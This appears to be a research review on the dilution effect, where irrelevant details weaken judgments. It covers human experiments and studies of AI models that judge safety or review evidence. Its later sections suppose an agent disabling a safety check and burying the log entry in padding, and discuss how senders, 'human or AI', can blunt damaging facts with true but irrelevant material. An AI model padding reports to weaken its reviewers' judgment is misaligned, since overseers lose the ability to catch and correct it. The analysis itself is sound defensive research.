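People given more information may feel surer of their answers even when the answers are no better. In *Additional information*, Collins cites a 1965 study by Stuart Oskamp in which psychologists received a patient's case in stages and made clinical judgments at each stage. Their accuracy soon stopped improving, but their confidence kept rising.

*Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence* (Tsai, Klayman and Hastie, 2008) found a similar pattern in three studies. In one of them, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011), experts in college football predicted the results of games. The experts saw statistics about the teams but not their names. Trading Game, a website for investors, reports that the statistics came in blocks of six. After each block, the experts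 made a new forecast and stated their confidence, until they had seen up to 30 items.

Tsai and colleagues found that confidence rose more than accuracy as people got more information. They suggest that people don't allow for the limits on how much information they can use. A person who gets 30 statistics expects to do better than a person who gets six, and would be right if both could use everything they had. But if most of the benefit comes from the first few items, the rest mainly increase confidence.

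Extra information can even reduce accuracy while people believe it is helping them. Hall, Ariss and Todorov (2007), in *The illusion of knowledge*, asked basketball fans to predict games from statistics, with or without the names of the teams. Fans who knew the names relied less on the statistics and made worse predictions. In an experiment with real bets, they earned less money but still believed that knowing the names had helped. Team names are relevant, since fans know a lot about the teams, but familiar facts can lead people to give less weight to better ones.

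Irrelevant information can dilute a person's judgment and still make them more confident in it. Suppose a manager reads only that a supplier has missed two loan payments, and puts the chance of its failing within a year at 60%. After reading 40 more pages about the supplier's offices and history, the manager might lower the estimate to 45% but feel surer of it than of the first, having read the whole file. That would be worse than dilution alone, because people who feel well informed have less reason to check their estimates.

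It is unclear how often extra information raises confidence. Hartmann and Weißenberger list seven results on confidence among people who received more information. Six show no clear change and one shows a fall. Irrelevant material also lowered confidence in Kohl and colleagues' pixel experiments. The results may differ because Tsai and colleagues' football experts saw their information grow block by block, whereas someone who receives a single large file has no smaller one to compare it with. The kind of information may matter too, since the football experts received relevant statistics, which give people a more plausible reason to feel confident than white pixels do.

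### The interview that made predictions worse

Employers and universities often interview candidates whose records they already have. An unstructured interview, in which interviewers ask whatever they like, predicts performance poorly, but many people assume it can't do harm. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, tested that assumption with 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University.

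Each participant interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted the student's grade average for a particular semester. Just before predicting, participants learned the student's average from earlier semesters, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor available. Most participants also predicted the grade average of a second student they had not interviewed.

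In some of the interviews, the later answers had nothing to do with the interviewee's real habits. Participants in one group could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began to answer by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The answer was yes if both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, and no otherwise. For example, the interviewee would answer no to "Do you study every night?" because E is in the first half and N is in the second.

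In a second study, 64 people watched recorded interviews instead of conducting them. The table shows the correlation between their predictions and the grades students later received. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match in ranking and spacing, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Basis for the prediction | Study 1 (conducted the interview) | Study 2 (watched a recording) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone, without human judgment | 0.65 | 0.37 |
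| Participants without an interview | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| Participants with an interview | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In the first study, interviewing a student roughly halved the correlation. In the second, watching an interview made almost no difference, mainly because predictions made without an interview were already poor. When Dana and colleagues combined the two studies, interviews made predictions significantly worse overall.

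Participants didn't notice that the random interviews were worthless. Those who had conducted them rated the usefulness of the information at 3.31 on a four-point scale, compared with 3.00 for interviews with honest answers to the same type of question. Neither that difference nor the difference in accuracy was significant. Of the 32 people in the second study who watched a random interview, 19 thought it was genuine, even though the researchers had told them that half were random. In a third study, 96 of 169 students ranked a random interview above no interview as an aid to accurate prediction.

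Dana and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to dilution, but their figures suggest a different kind of error from the one people made about Robert. If interviews had only pulled every forecast the same proportion of the way toward the average, the correlation would not have changed, because a correlation doesn't depend on how spread out the predictions are. For each additional grade point that students earned, predictions rose by 0.51 points without an interview and 0.23 points with one. Together with the correlations, this implies that predictions were nearly as widely spread after an interview as without one. Participants still distinguished between students without much more caution, but in ways that had little to do with the students' grades.

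The damage therefore seems to come mostly from reading meaning into what the interviewee said. Earlier grades, the best evidence, still had less influence on predictions than they should have. *Using narratives and numbers in performance prediction* (Niessen, Kausel and Neumann, 2022) describes a 2016 study by Kausel and colleagues that supports this interpretation. Participants who received interview ratings in addition to better predictors gave the ratings too much weight and the better predictors too little, and made less accurate predictions.

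The size of the harm in the first study is uncertain. The correlations rest on only seven semester averages from five interviewees. Participants also made their no-interview prediction last, and about a different student, so practice may have improved it. Dana and colleagues concede that people who have just spent 20 minutes interviewing someone may feel obliged to use what they heard, though employers probably feel the same obligation.

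Giving weak information more weight doesn't always reduce accuracy. Niessen and colleagues asked 68 psychology students to predict applicants' academic success from school grades, an admission test and a personal statement, and told them the statement was a poor predictor. The students gave the statement somewhat more weight when they read it as text than when they saw it as a numerical rating, but their predictions were equally accurate either way. Because everyone saw the statement in some form, the experiment does not show whether leaving it out would have helped.

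The interview experiment is informative about overload because participants received the most important fact at the last moment, with a note about its value. They can hardly have missed or forgotten it, so we need another explanation for why they used it poorly.

### A test that separates overload from dilution

Overload can make a reader miss a fact completely, while dilution makes a reader give less weight to a fact they have seen. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the averages that most experiments report.

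Suppose that readers who see only a damaging fact put the chance of fraud at 80%, and readers who see no evidence put it at 50%. When the fact is in a long report, the average estimate falls to 70%. If the cause is dilution, most readers may have answered about 70%. If it is overload, two thirds may have found the fact and answered 80%, while the rest missed it and answered 50%. Marking the fact clearly would reduce overload's effect but might do little about dilution.

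Another problem with most overload experiments is that the researchers changed the quantity and relevance of the information together. In 1980, for example, Casey found that people predicted bankruptcy better when they received balance sheets and income statements along with financial ratios. Adding the notes to the accounts did not improve their predictions further. The notes may have been too much to process, or they may have contained nothing useful. To tell which, a researcher needs to know how accurate a perfect reader would be with each set of documents, perhaps by using a statistical model to make the same predictions.

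A clean test would keep the relevant facts constant and vary only the number of irrelevant ones, so that the correct answer is the same in every condition. It would also vary the time available and show some readers the crucial fact again just before they decide. The two explanations predict different results in such a test.

| Condition | If overload is the cause | If dilution is the cause |
|---|---|---|
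| A few irrelevant sentences, plenty of time | Full response to the fact | Weaker response |
| Many irrelevant pages, little time | Some readers respond fully, others hardly at all | Most readers respond somewhat less |
| The same pages, more time | Response recovers | Little recovery, perhaps a further loss |
| The same pages, fact shown again at the end | Response recovers | Response stays weak |

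The prediction of a further loss is based on Glover's auditors, who showed less dilution under time pressure. The number of irrelevant items is less useful for distinguishing the causes. On Iselin's account, even the first irrelevant item takes some effort to filter out, so overload could also cause a gradual decline rather than a sudden one.

Showing the fact again is better than only asking readers afterwards whether they remember it. People who remember it may be more careful readers in general, so comparing them with people who forgot it doesn't isolate the effect of memory. If the researchers choose at random who sees the fact twice, the groups should be equally careful. But repeating a fact may make it seem more important. Readers of the short version should therefore see it twice as well, so that any remaining difference comes from the irrelevant pages.

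## Can true but irrelevant details be used to blunt a damaging fact?

Overload and dilution could both help someone who must disclose a damaging fact but doesn't want anyone to act on it. Careful reading protects against overload but not against dilution, which a sender could cause without writing anything false. Albertazzi and colleagues raise this possibility in their Siena study, which is the best evidence that irrelevant details can undo a conclusion people have already reached. Experiments on drug advertisements and consumer products are closer to real communication, but their results are less consistent.

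### Three versions of one investigation

The researchers registered their plan in advance and randomly assigned the 379 participants to three versions of the same problem. One group followed the story about thefts in a small town. A clue might reveal that a suspect had a gambling problem and owed people money, while a neutral clue might describe a stolen antique necklace or report that the mayor had offered a reward. A second group followed the same story but saw a message that there was no new information in place of each neutral clue. A third group saw coloured balls drawn from an urn, with white balls as the neutral signals.

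The probabilities were the same in every version, and on average a quarter of the signals were neutral. Participants stated their belief on a scale from 0 to 1 before the first signal and after each of the ten signals.

| | Story clues | No-information messages | Coloured balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 112 | 139 |
| How often beliefs changed after a neutral signal | 76.3% | 61.7% | 63.6% |
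| Average size of the change | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| Participants classed as resetting to 50% | 36.7% | 8.9% | 21.6% |
| Participants classed as ignoring neutral signals | 46.9% | 83.0% | 65.5% |

A neutral signal should not change a person's answer. But people adjusted their answers more often than not even after a message that they had learned nothing, so some of the change in every group reflects a tendency to adjust without new information. Adjustments after that message were only about 5 points on a 100-point scale, while irrelevant story clues produced changes nearly three times as large.

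### Back to 50 percent

Many of the changes in the story group ended at exactly 50%, including some by people who had just been fairly sure who the thief was. Albertazzi and colleagues call this a belief reset. Unlike ordinary dilution, which only weakens a fact's influence, a reset removes it entirely.

An average can hide whether everyone became slightly less sure or a few people became much less sure. If one person in four drops from 90% to 50% and the others stay at 90%, the group's average falls to 80%, just as it would if everyone dropped to 80%. Most of the older experiments reported only averages, so some of the dilution in them may have come from a minority who disregarded the evidence altogether.

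A reset can discard a lot of evidence. Each clue that names a suspect has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so if one suspect is ahead by four clues, the odds that he is guilty are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 84%. After a reset to 50%, it would take another four-clue lead to return to 84%. When one suspect was ahead by four clues, resets were 28 percentage points more common with story clues than with no-information messages. For smaller leads, the gap was 15 to 23 points.

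The evidence that a story causes more resets than coloured balls do is weaker. More people in the story group fitted the resetting rule, but the differences between the two groups in how often resets occurred at each size of lead were small enough to be due to chance.

People who answered 50% might have been pausing for a round before returning to their earlier belief. To check, the researchers looked at cases where the next signal pointed to one of the answers. If people had returned to their earlier belief, their next answer should have reflected both that belief and the new signal. In the story group, it fell short of that by 18.9 points on average. It differed by only 3.8 points from the answer of someone starting afresh from 50%, and that gap was not statistically significant. People in this group therefore seem to have continued to disregard the earlier evidence, at least for one more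 round.

The percentages of participants who reset are only approximate. The researchers classified each person by which of four rules best fitted their answers. Two of the rules respond sensibly to informative signals and differ only in whether they return to 50% after a neutral one. The other two jump to complete certainty after every informative signal, and one of these also returns to 50% after a neutral one. This second resetting rule fitted another 10.2% of the story group, so nearly half the group fitted a resetting rule. But with ten rounds and a 25% chance of a neutral signal in each, the average person saw only two or three neutral signals, too few to classify individuals reliably.

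### Why exactly 50 percent?

Random error would scatter answers around a person's real belief instead of piling them up at one number. The slider also had no starting position that could have suggested 50%. Albertazzi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant clues may make people unsure which probabilities to trust, so 50% appeals to them as a safe answer.

The payment rule made it literally safe. Participants earned

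points = 100 × [1 − (truth − answer)²]

where the truth is 0 or 1 and 100 points are worth one euro. An answer of 0.5 earns 75 points whoever is guilty. Someone who is 80% sure can expect 84 points for saying so, which means that retreating to 50% costs only nine cents on average. Some participants may have chosen the guaranteed payment while still privately suspecting the same man. The experiment measured reported beliefs, and we don't know whether these people would also have refused to name a culprit.

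The content of the clues may have contributed too. At least three of the ten neutral clues describe a failure to find evidence: broken security cameras, a hidden camera that caught nothing incriminating and an anonymous letter without proof. Participants knew that such clues were equally likely whoever was guilty, so changing their answer was still an error. But a reminder of how little anyone knows prompts an answer of "50%" more naturally than a description of a necklace does. The clues' content can't be the whole explanation, because white balls also caused resets.

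Unlike the clues, the no-information messages contain no irrelevant details and tell people directly that they have learned nothing. The comparison suggests that leaving out irrelevant details would help, but some of the benefit may come from that direct statement.

### How long a reset could delay a decision

To estimate how much resets delay a decision, Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who keep receiving signals until they are sure enough to act. The simulated people start at 50% and apply Bayes' rule to informative signals. After a neutral signal, they either keep their belief or reset it to 50%, with probabilities estimated from the experiment. The table shows the median number of signals they needed.

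| Certainty required | Perfect Bayesian | No-information messages | Coloured balls | Story clues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 90% | 26 | 28 | 36 | 39 |
| 95% | 40 | 42 | 61 | 74 |

The delay grows with the certainty required. One suspect has to be ahead by four clues for a person to be 80% sure, and by eight for 95%. Reaching the larger lead takes longer, so more neutral signals arrive in the meantime, and each may return the person's belief to its starting point.

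The figure of 74 signals depends on extrapolation, because the experiment had only ten rounds and one answer was ahead by five or more signals in just 28 of the 952 neutral rounds. The simulation also gives everyone with the same belief the same chance of a reset, whereas the classification suggests that some people reset habitually and others hardly ever do. Under the stated probabilities, someone who reset after every neutral signal would need more than 500 signals on average to reach 95%, while someone who never reset would need about 50. In a real group, irrelevant details might therefore barely slow most readers but keep a minority from ever becoming sure.

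### What changes when someone chooses the details

Albertazzi and colleagues point out that a sender can benefit from resets without persuading anyone of a falsehood. If the truth is unfavourable to the sender, stopping others from reaching a firm conclusion may be enough. Fact-checking would not prevent this, because every statement would be true. They cite a 2026 study by Mattozzi and colleagues, in which politicians who were fact-checked made fewer false statements but replaced them with unverifiable ones or with silence. Irrelevant true statements would be another substitute for false ones.

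In the experiment, a random process chose the clues, and the participants knew it. A real sender could use a much higher share of irrelevant details than the experiment's one signal in four and place them right after the damaging fact, which might make the effect larger. But readers might also ask why the sender had included them.

A reset to 50% also helps the sender only if the reader wouldn't act at 50%. Suppose a damaging fact raises a manager's estimate that a supplier is committing fraud from 2% to 20%, and she investigates anything above 10%. If irrelevant details then raised her estimate to 50%, she would be more alarmed. In Siena, 50% was a sensible starting point, so returning to it cancelled the evidence. But most damaging facts concern unlikely events, where cancelling the evidence would mean returning to a low estimate, like the manager's 2%. We can't tell from the experiment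 whether people would return to that low estimate or move to 50%.

### Headaches next to suicidal thoughts

Television advertisements for prescription drugs in the United States often end with a long list of side effects, from deadly to trivial. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to disclose the risks so that viewers don't hear only about the benefits. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, tested whether listing trivial side effects makes the serious ones seem less worrying.

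In the first study, 804 Americans listened to a real advertisement for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78-second advertisement, and the rest heard a version three seconds shorter that didn't mention nausea, dry mouth or constipation. Later studies used printed material about other drugs, one of them fictional. Participants rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7.

| Drug and format | Serious and minor side effects | Serious side effects only | Difference in standard deviations |
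|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta, audio advertisement | 5.43 | 5.62 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta, print advertisement | 4.09 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Abilify, one-page fact box | 5.33 | 5.74 | 0.37 |
| Concerta, advertising text | 5.13 | 5.47 | 0.30 |
| Fictional sleeping pill, short description | 5.52 | 5.85 | 0.33 |

Every difference was statistically significant. The average effect across these studies and one more was 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37), which is small but consistent.

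Inattention doesn't explain the result, because people who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard only those (3.18 on average, against 2.78) and still rated the drug as less harmful. Among people who heard only the serious side effects, those who remembered more of them gave higher severity ratings, but remembering more made no significant difference among people who also heard the minor ones.

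Minor side effects are weak evidence of harm, unlike the necklace in Siena, which was irrelevant. A drug that can cause suicidal thoughts and headaches is at least slightly worse than an otherwise identical drug that causes only suicidal thoughts. The ratings should therefore have risen a little, so the error is larger than the fall alone suggests. Because the minor side effects were relevant, the studies show weak evidence diluting strong evidence, but they don't establish that an irrelevant detail would have the same effect.

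The wording of one question could explain part of the result. When people rate how serious a drug's side effects are, they may reasonably think of the typical side effect on the list, and adding a headache makes the typical one milder. But in four of the studies, Sivanathan and Kakkar also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, where thinking of the typical side effect makes little sense. Those ratings fell too, by 0.3 to 0.4 points.

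The full list may also have seemed less severe because including side effects as minor as dry mouth made it look complete, whereas a list of four frightening side effects leaves readers wondering what else the drug does. To test whether averaging was responsible, the researchers showed a third group the full list for the fictional drug, with the serious side effects in larger, bold red type. Rated severity rose to 5.84, almost the same as when people saw only the serious side effects. This list was just as complete, so completeness alone can't explain the lower ratings. But large red type may make any side effect seem worse, and no group saw the serious side effects alone in red.

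Sivanathan and Kakkar conclude that listing every side effect makes a drug more attractive, but their evidence for this is much weaker. In at least three of the studies, adding the minor side effects had no significant direct effect on attractiveness. They found only an indirect link, in which people who thought the side effects were less severe also found the drug more attractive. A small change in how people rate a risk may not change what they do.

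### The regulator's own tests

The FDA had already run a related experiment, published three months before Sivanathan and Kakkar's. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues (2018), in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure*, showed television advertisements to three groups of 500 adults who reported having depression, insomnia or high cholesterol. Some saw the full list of risks, and others saw only those that were serious or that a patient could do something about. According to *FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info* (Mezher, 2017), the shorter lists had 8 risks instead of 17 for Abilify, 6 instead of 11 for Lunesta and 4 instead of 6 for the cholesterol drug Crestor.

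People in all three groups remembered the important risks better after seeing the shorter list, which is consistent with the full list overloading them. Perceived severity differed between the versions only in the depression group, so at most one of the three groups can support Sivanathan and Kakkar's finding. With 500 people split about evenly, each comparison had roughly a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.285 standard deviations. That chance falls to about 50% if the effect is closer to the 0.17 found for the audio advertisement, the nearest match to television. The two null results suggest that the effect is smaller on television than in print, but they don't rule out an effect on television.

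The agency was considering changing its policy at the time. RAPS (2017), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the change would let companies list only severe, serious or actionable risks in broadcast advertisements if they told viewers that the list was incomplete.

Later studies in the FDA's *Completed Research Projects* had mixed results. In television advertisements that gave figures for a drug's risks, covering several categories of risk lowered perceived risk more than covering one did. This looks like dilution, but figures can also legitimately reassure people by showing that a side effect is rare. In a study of print advertisements, people spent longer on versions with more risk information and sometimes remembered more risks. Neither project was designed to test dilution, but the second suggests that people don't always absorb less from a longer warning.

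### When irrelevant details have no effect, or the opposite one

Drug companies have to list side effects, but they choose what else to say about their products. Still, no one could count on irrelevant product information to weaken a judgment, because it affected the shoppers Meyvis and Janiszewski studied only when they read with a particular benefit in mind.

If their explanation holds for harms as well as benefits, the result would also depend on the reader's question. Irrelevant details would help a company disclosing a safety problem if readers were asking whether the product is dangerous, because the details would not confirm the danger. The same details would hurt the company if readers were asking whether the product is safe.

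Some irrelevant details strengthen a judgment. *The Dilution Effect: The Influence of Expertise and Abstraction on Consumers' Judgments of Products* (Manoel, 2010) describes a shampoo advertised as containing silk, although a company spokesman conceded that silk does nothing for hair. Marketing researchers found in 1994 that people can prefer a brand with a distinctive but useless feature like this. In Manoel's experiment, with 60 participants, concrete irrelevant details weakened the beliefs of people who knew little about the type of product, while vague ones could strengthen them. People who knew a lot were unaffected. The sample is too small to support firm conclusions, but Shelton found a similar benefit of experience among auditors.

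*Positively useless* reports experiments in which adding an irrelevant online review to favourable ones improved people's impression of a product, but only if the irrelevant review carried a negative label, such as a one-star rating. Readers may have concluded that a product must be good if its critics have nothing relevant to complain about. If so, a sender would gain more by disclosing trivial faults than by adding neutral facts.

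Damaging claims may also resist dilution better than favourable ones. In *The asymmetrical force of persuasive knowledge across the positive–negative divide*, Nordmo and Selart (2015) report experiments in which irrelevant statements weakened strong arguments for carbon capture and storage but not strong arguments against it. McHugh and Igou found nearly the reverse for moral character, where dilution was more robust for bad actors, perhaps because people judge a technology by its worst risk but a person by their whole character. Whatever the reason, a sender can't assume that bad news will be easier or harder to dilute than good news.

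### The suspicious reader

The main objection to the idea that senders can exploit dilution is that readers know who wrote the report. If a company surrounds its safety record with remarks about its new offices, readers may conclude that the record is bad. The padding would then backfire, as the weak sticks did in Barnett and colleagues' game.

Padding is stronger evidence of concealment when honest senders rarely do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of senders who are concealing a problem pad their reports, and that 40% of honest senders do so too, just to be thorough. A padded report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of concealment. If only 5% of honest senders padded their reports, the ratio would be 12. Suspicion of padding therefore works well as a defence where reports are normally short, but not against a sender, human or AI, that writes at length about everything.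 It is no use where the law dictates the contents, because a drug company that lists dry mouth as a legal requirement reveals nothing about its motives.

Many people also don't become suspicious when they have reason to. Nordmo and Selart gave people strong arguments about an ocean-farming company, sometimes adding a weak one, such as its switch to more eco-friendly light bulbs. The weak arguments made people more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, but only if they were generally very resistant to being influenced.

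Suspicion also takes mental effort. Nordmo and Selart review experiments in which people knew that a message was meant to persuade them. Three favourable claims worked better than two, but a fourth made people sceptical. When the experimenters distracted them, the fourth claim increased persuasion. Those claims were relevant, so the experiments are about excess more than dilution, but they suggest that a long padded report could use up the attention a reader needs to question it.

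A suspicious reader may also end up doubting everything, which suits a sender who wants nobody to act. *'Flooding' using disinformation* (Szegőfi, Altay and Heintz, 2026) tested a related tactic on 2,607 people. Participants read a mock social media feed about sunscreen or genetically modified crops, with one accurate post and either one or five inaccurate ones. The accurate post always came from someone with relevant expertise and the inaccurate ones from people without it, so readers had an easy way to tell which to trust. The extra falsehoods still shifted attitudes in some cases, and they made people more uncertain and overloaded. These readers could have noticed that the posts conflicted. True details about a company's offices don't conflict with its safety record, so they give readers less reason to become suspicious.

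## Do AI models that review evidence show dilution?

The readers in those experiments were people, but an AI model now often reads a report first, and sometimes no person reads it. For example, researchers usually test whether an AI agent behaves safely by giving a second model a written policy and a record of what the agent did, then asking it to judge the behavior safe or unsafe. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, point out that decisions about deploying models rest on these verdicts.

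A reviewing model helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the person it assists. If irrelevant details weaken both their judgments, the model may pass a padded report and the person may take that as confirmation. Experiments show that irrelevant text affects models, especially when they answer without reasoning first, but most of these experiments measured something other than dilution.

### Wrong answers, missed facts and weaker judgments

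Suppose an agent switched off a safety check, and the log entry recording this sits among hundreds of irrelevant ones. A reviewing model shows dilution, in the psychologists' sense, if it reports the entry correctly but rates it as less serious than it would have if the entry had come alone. Missing the entry is a different error, and so is giving a wrong answer, for example by using an irrelevant timestamp to calculate how long the check was off. Reviewing models' known preference for longer answers is also a separate bias.

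Computer scientists use "dilution" more loosely. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) uses it for a test of how well models pick out harmful sentences as the surrounding text grows. Two families of open models, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral, gradually did worse, but the test measured missed facts rather than weakened judgments. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) uses "context dilution" for a test that counted wrong answers to multiple-choice legal questions placed between two blocks of 10 or 30 irrelevant sentences.

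### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Much of the research on irrelevant text has used school arithmetic, where every problem has one right answer. In 2023, Shi and colleagues found that models solved significantly fewer problems when the text included irrelevant information. *Enhancing Robustness in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that those additions did not mislead the GPT-3.5 models, so the team wrote more misleading ones. For example, a problem about how many shirts Enrique sold might add that he thinks seven a day is best for profit. Such sentences lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 77.8% to 55.2% when it reasoned step by step.

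They also asked the model separately whether each problem contained irrelevant information, and what it was. In 538 cases, the model solved the original problem but failed once the irrelevant sentence was added. It correctly identified that sentence in 378 of these cases (70%). Meyvis and Janiszewski's shoppers had the same difficulty, but it weakened their belief in a product rather than leading them to a wrong calculation.

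*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (Qu and Gomes, 2026) examines the internal workings of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, to show how a distracting clause can cause errors. Qu and Gomes found that the model reduces a problem to its structure, plans which operations to perform, fills in the numbers and then calculates. A distracting clause disrupts the planning, so the model performs the wrong calculation. When the researchers strengthened the internal components that counteract the wrong plan, the model solved about half of the problems it had been failing.

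The content of the clause mattered more than its length. Clauses that seemed to call for another calculation lowered accuracy the most. Neutral filler with the same numbers lowered it less, and filler without numbers had no detectable effect.

Irrelevant text also affects some models more than others. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added increasing amounts of irrelevant but plausible text to 100 school problems. A model counted as collapsing if its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the original problems. GPT-4o-mini collapsed with the added text, while Gemini 2.5 Flash handled it well. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence about the best current ones. Arithmetic is also a poor test of dilution, however capable the model, because a sum contains no evidence that could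 be given slightly more or less weight.

### Is there enough information to decide?

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, asked models to judge whether a medical case contains enough information for a decision, a task closer to a reviewer's. They built the cases from 15 scoring systems that doctors use. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates the risk of stroke in people with an irregular heartbeat. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

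An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the case is decidable even if the rest of the history is missing. Another patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and the record omits age and any earlier stroke. That patient could have one to four points, so the case is undecidable.

Each model saw 120 pairs of cases and had to pick the decidable case in each pair. The researchers then added irrelevant text to one case in each pair. The shortest addition was one sentence, such as "Family history included maternal osteoarthritis", about as long as one relevant fact. The longest made the case roughly four times as long, though the result was still only a short paragraph.

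They padded the decidable case in one set of trials and the undecidable case in another. Across both sets, a model that ignored the padding would pick the padded case 50% of the time. The table gives the actual percentages, calculated from the error rates Watanabe and colleagues report. "With reasoning" means the highest reasoning setting they tested for each model. The Qwen models are open models with 9, 27 and 35 billion parameters.

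| Model | One sentence, no reasoning | Four times the length, no reasoning | One sentence, with reasoning | Four times the length, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 33% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33% | 17% | 51% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 32% | 16% | 45% | 50% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40% | 22% | 48% | 46% |

Without reasoning, one irrelevant sentence made all five models less inclined to call a case decidable. More padding strengthened the effect considerably in every model except GPT-5.5. Reasoning removed most of the effect, but Claude Opus 4.5 still had a statistically significant bias against the padded case when padding doubled or quadrupled the text's length.

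The large effects without reasoning came from models that were not far from guessing. They chose wrongly in 34% to 43% of the unpadded pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When a model can barely distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, any visible difference between the two cases may sway its choice. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, however, made so few errors (1.7%) that the test could hardly have detected a bias.

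The researchers also added a relevant fact that left the undecidable case undecidable. This made models more inclined to call it decidable, and reasoning did not remove that error. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.5 chose wrongly in 12.5% of the original pairs and 23.3% of those with the extra fact. Relevant and irrelevant additions of the same length had opposite effects, so length alone does not explain the results. The models may have responded to the proportion of the text that was relevant, much as people's estimates in Shanteau's experiment followed the share of white beads.

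This resembles dilution, because facts that settled a question seemed less sufficient to the models when an irrelevant sentence was added. But the models judged whether the evidence was sufficient, not how strongly it supported a conclusion, and they compared two cases instead of rating one. A reviewing model with this bias might ask for more information when a report already contains enough to act on.

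### Diagnosis from evidence that arrives in steps

Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, tested nine models on 1,050 cases drawn from published medical reports. For each case, a model received ten possible diagnoses and then about 26 findings, one at a time. After each finding, it could wait for more or commit to a diagnosis.

At several points in a case, the researchers added text with no new medical information, either a repeat of an earlier finding or an irrelevant statement such as "The weather is sunny today." The model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, was the least consistent.

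This doesn't show how much the irrelevant text mattered, because the researchers compared it with repeated evidence rather than with no added text. The difference may have come from the repetition pushing models toward a diagnosis, or from the remark about the weather. The researchers also measured the models' belief in each diagnosis before and after the addition, which could show whether belief weakened, but they compared the two kinds of text only on the models' responses. Some of the differences may reflect general instability, since in a separate check, reassigning the letters that labelled the ten diagnoses changed the final outcome in 9.7% to 28.8% of cases.

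The study's most striking results concern misleading evidence, so they do not measure the effect of irrelevant text. In 318 cases, the researchers inserted a weak or strong version of a finding that favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. When the finding came early in the case, the strong version raised belief in the wrong diagnosis by 11 to 25 percentage points more than the weak one did, and lowered accuracy by 1 to 27 points. Part of the extra belief remained after all the genuine evidence had arrived. But one of the inserted findings, an inflamed cervix, is real evidence of chronic cervicitis, so a model should give it some weight.

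Reasoning also helped less here than in the study by Watanabe and colleagues. The seven models tested with reasoning each gave a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in at least 94% of cases, and six were less accurate than they were without it. Reasoning that protects a model from one irrelevant sentence in a short case may therefore not improve its judgment of a long record.

### Does a model's estimate drift after neutral text?

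A direct test of dilution needs a model's numerical judgments from before and after it sees uninformative material. Zeng and Zhang (2026) came closest to such a test in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, then sent it another message and asked for a new estimate.

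The model's estimates did not change on the 4,545 occasions when the message was that no new measurements were available. When the message repeated the old measurements, the estimate stayed the same 97% of the time and moved by only 0.74 percentage points on average. Signs that the patient was getting worse did raise the estimate, by 16 to 45 points depending on how serious they were.

People in the Siena experiment often changed their answers after a message that there was no new information. Irrelevant story clues affected them much more, but Zeng and Zhang did not test any similar clues.

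Unlike a reviewer reading a report for the first time, the model was also given its previous estimate and told to keep or revise it, so it could simply copy the number. When the researchers changed that number from 10% to 90% and left the patient's data alone, the new estimate rose by 26 points. Although the model's estimates were stable, it was barely better than chance at predicting which patients would need a ventilator.

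Other research suggests that what a model already believes can lose influence when something new arrives. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how nine models changed their answers to arithmetic problems after receiving evidence that proposed a particular answer. For any two of the other answers, the result has roughly this form:

new odds = (earlier odds)ʷ

Under Bayes' rule, w would be 1 if the evidence did not favour either of those two answers. In the nine models, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. If a model had favoured one answer over another by 9 to 1, a w of 0.65 would reduce the odds to about 4.2 to 1, and a w of 0.20 to about 1.6 to 1. Neutral text that reduced the odds this much would cause severe dilution. But the new evidence in these tests always proposed an answer, so we can't tell from them what happens when the new text is irrelevant to the question.

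### Models that judge safety

Two studies used models as safety reviewers. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested how completely irrelevant information affects models that judge whether a user's request is safe. For most of them, the F1 score barely changed. This score combines how many of the harmful requests a judge catches with how many of its alarms are correct.

That result is reassuring about the judges' verdicts, but dilution could occur without changing them. A judge whose estimate of danger fell from 95% to 70% would still answer "unsafe", and its F1 would not change. A similar drop could change the verdict in a borderline case, and it would also matter if the judge's confidence determined whether a person looked at the request. Completely unrelated text may also be the easiest kind to dismiss, as it was for the people in Hilton and Fein's experiments.

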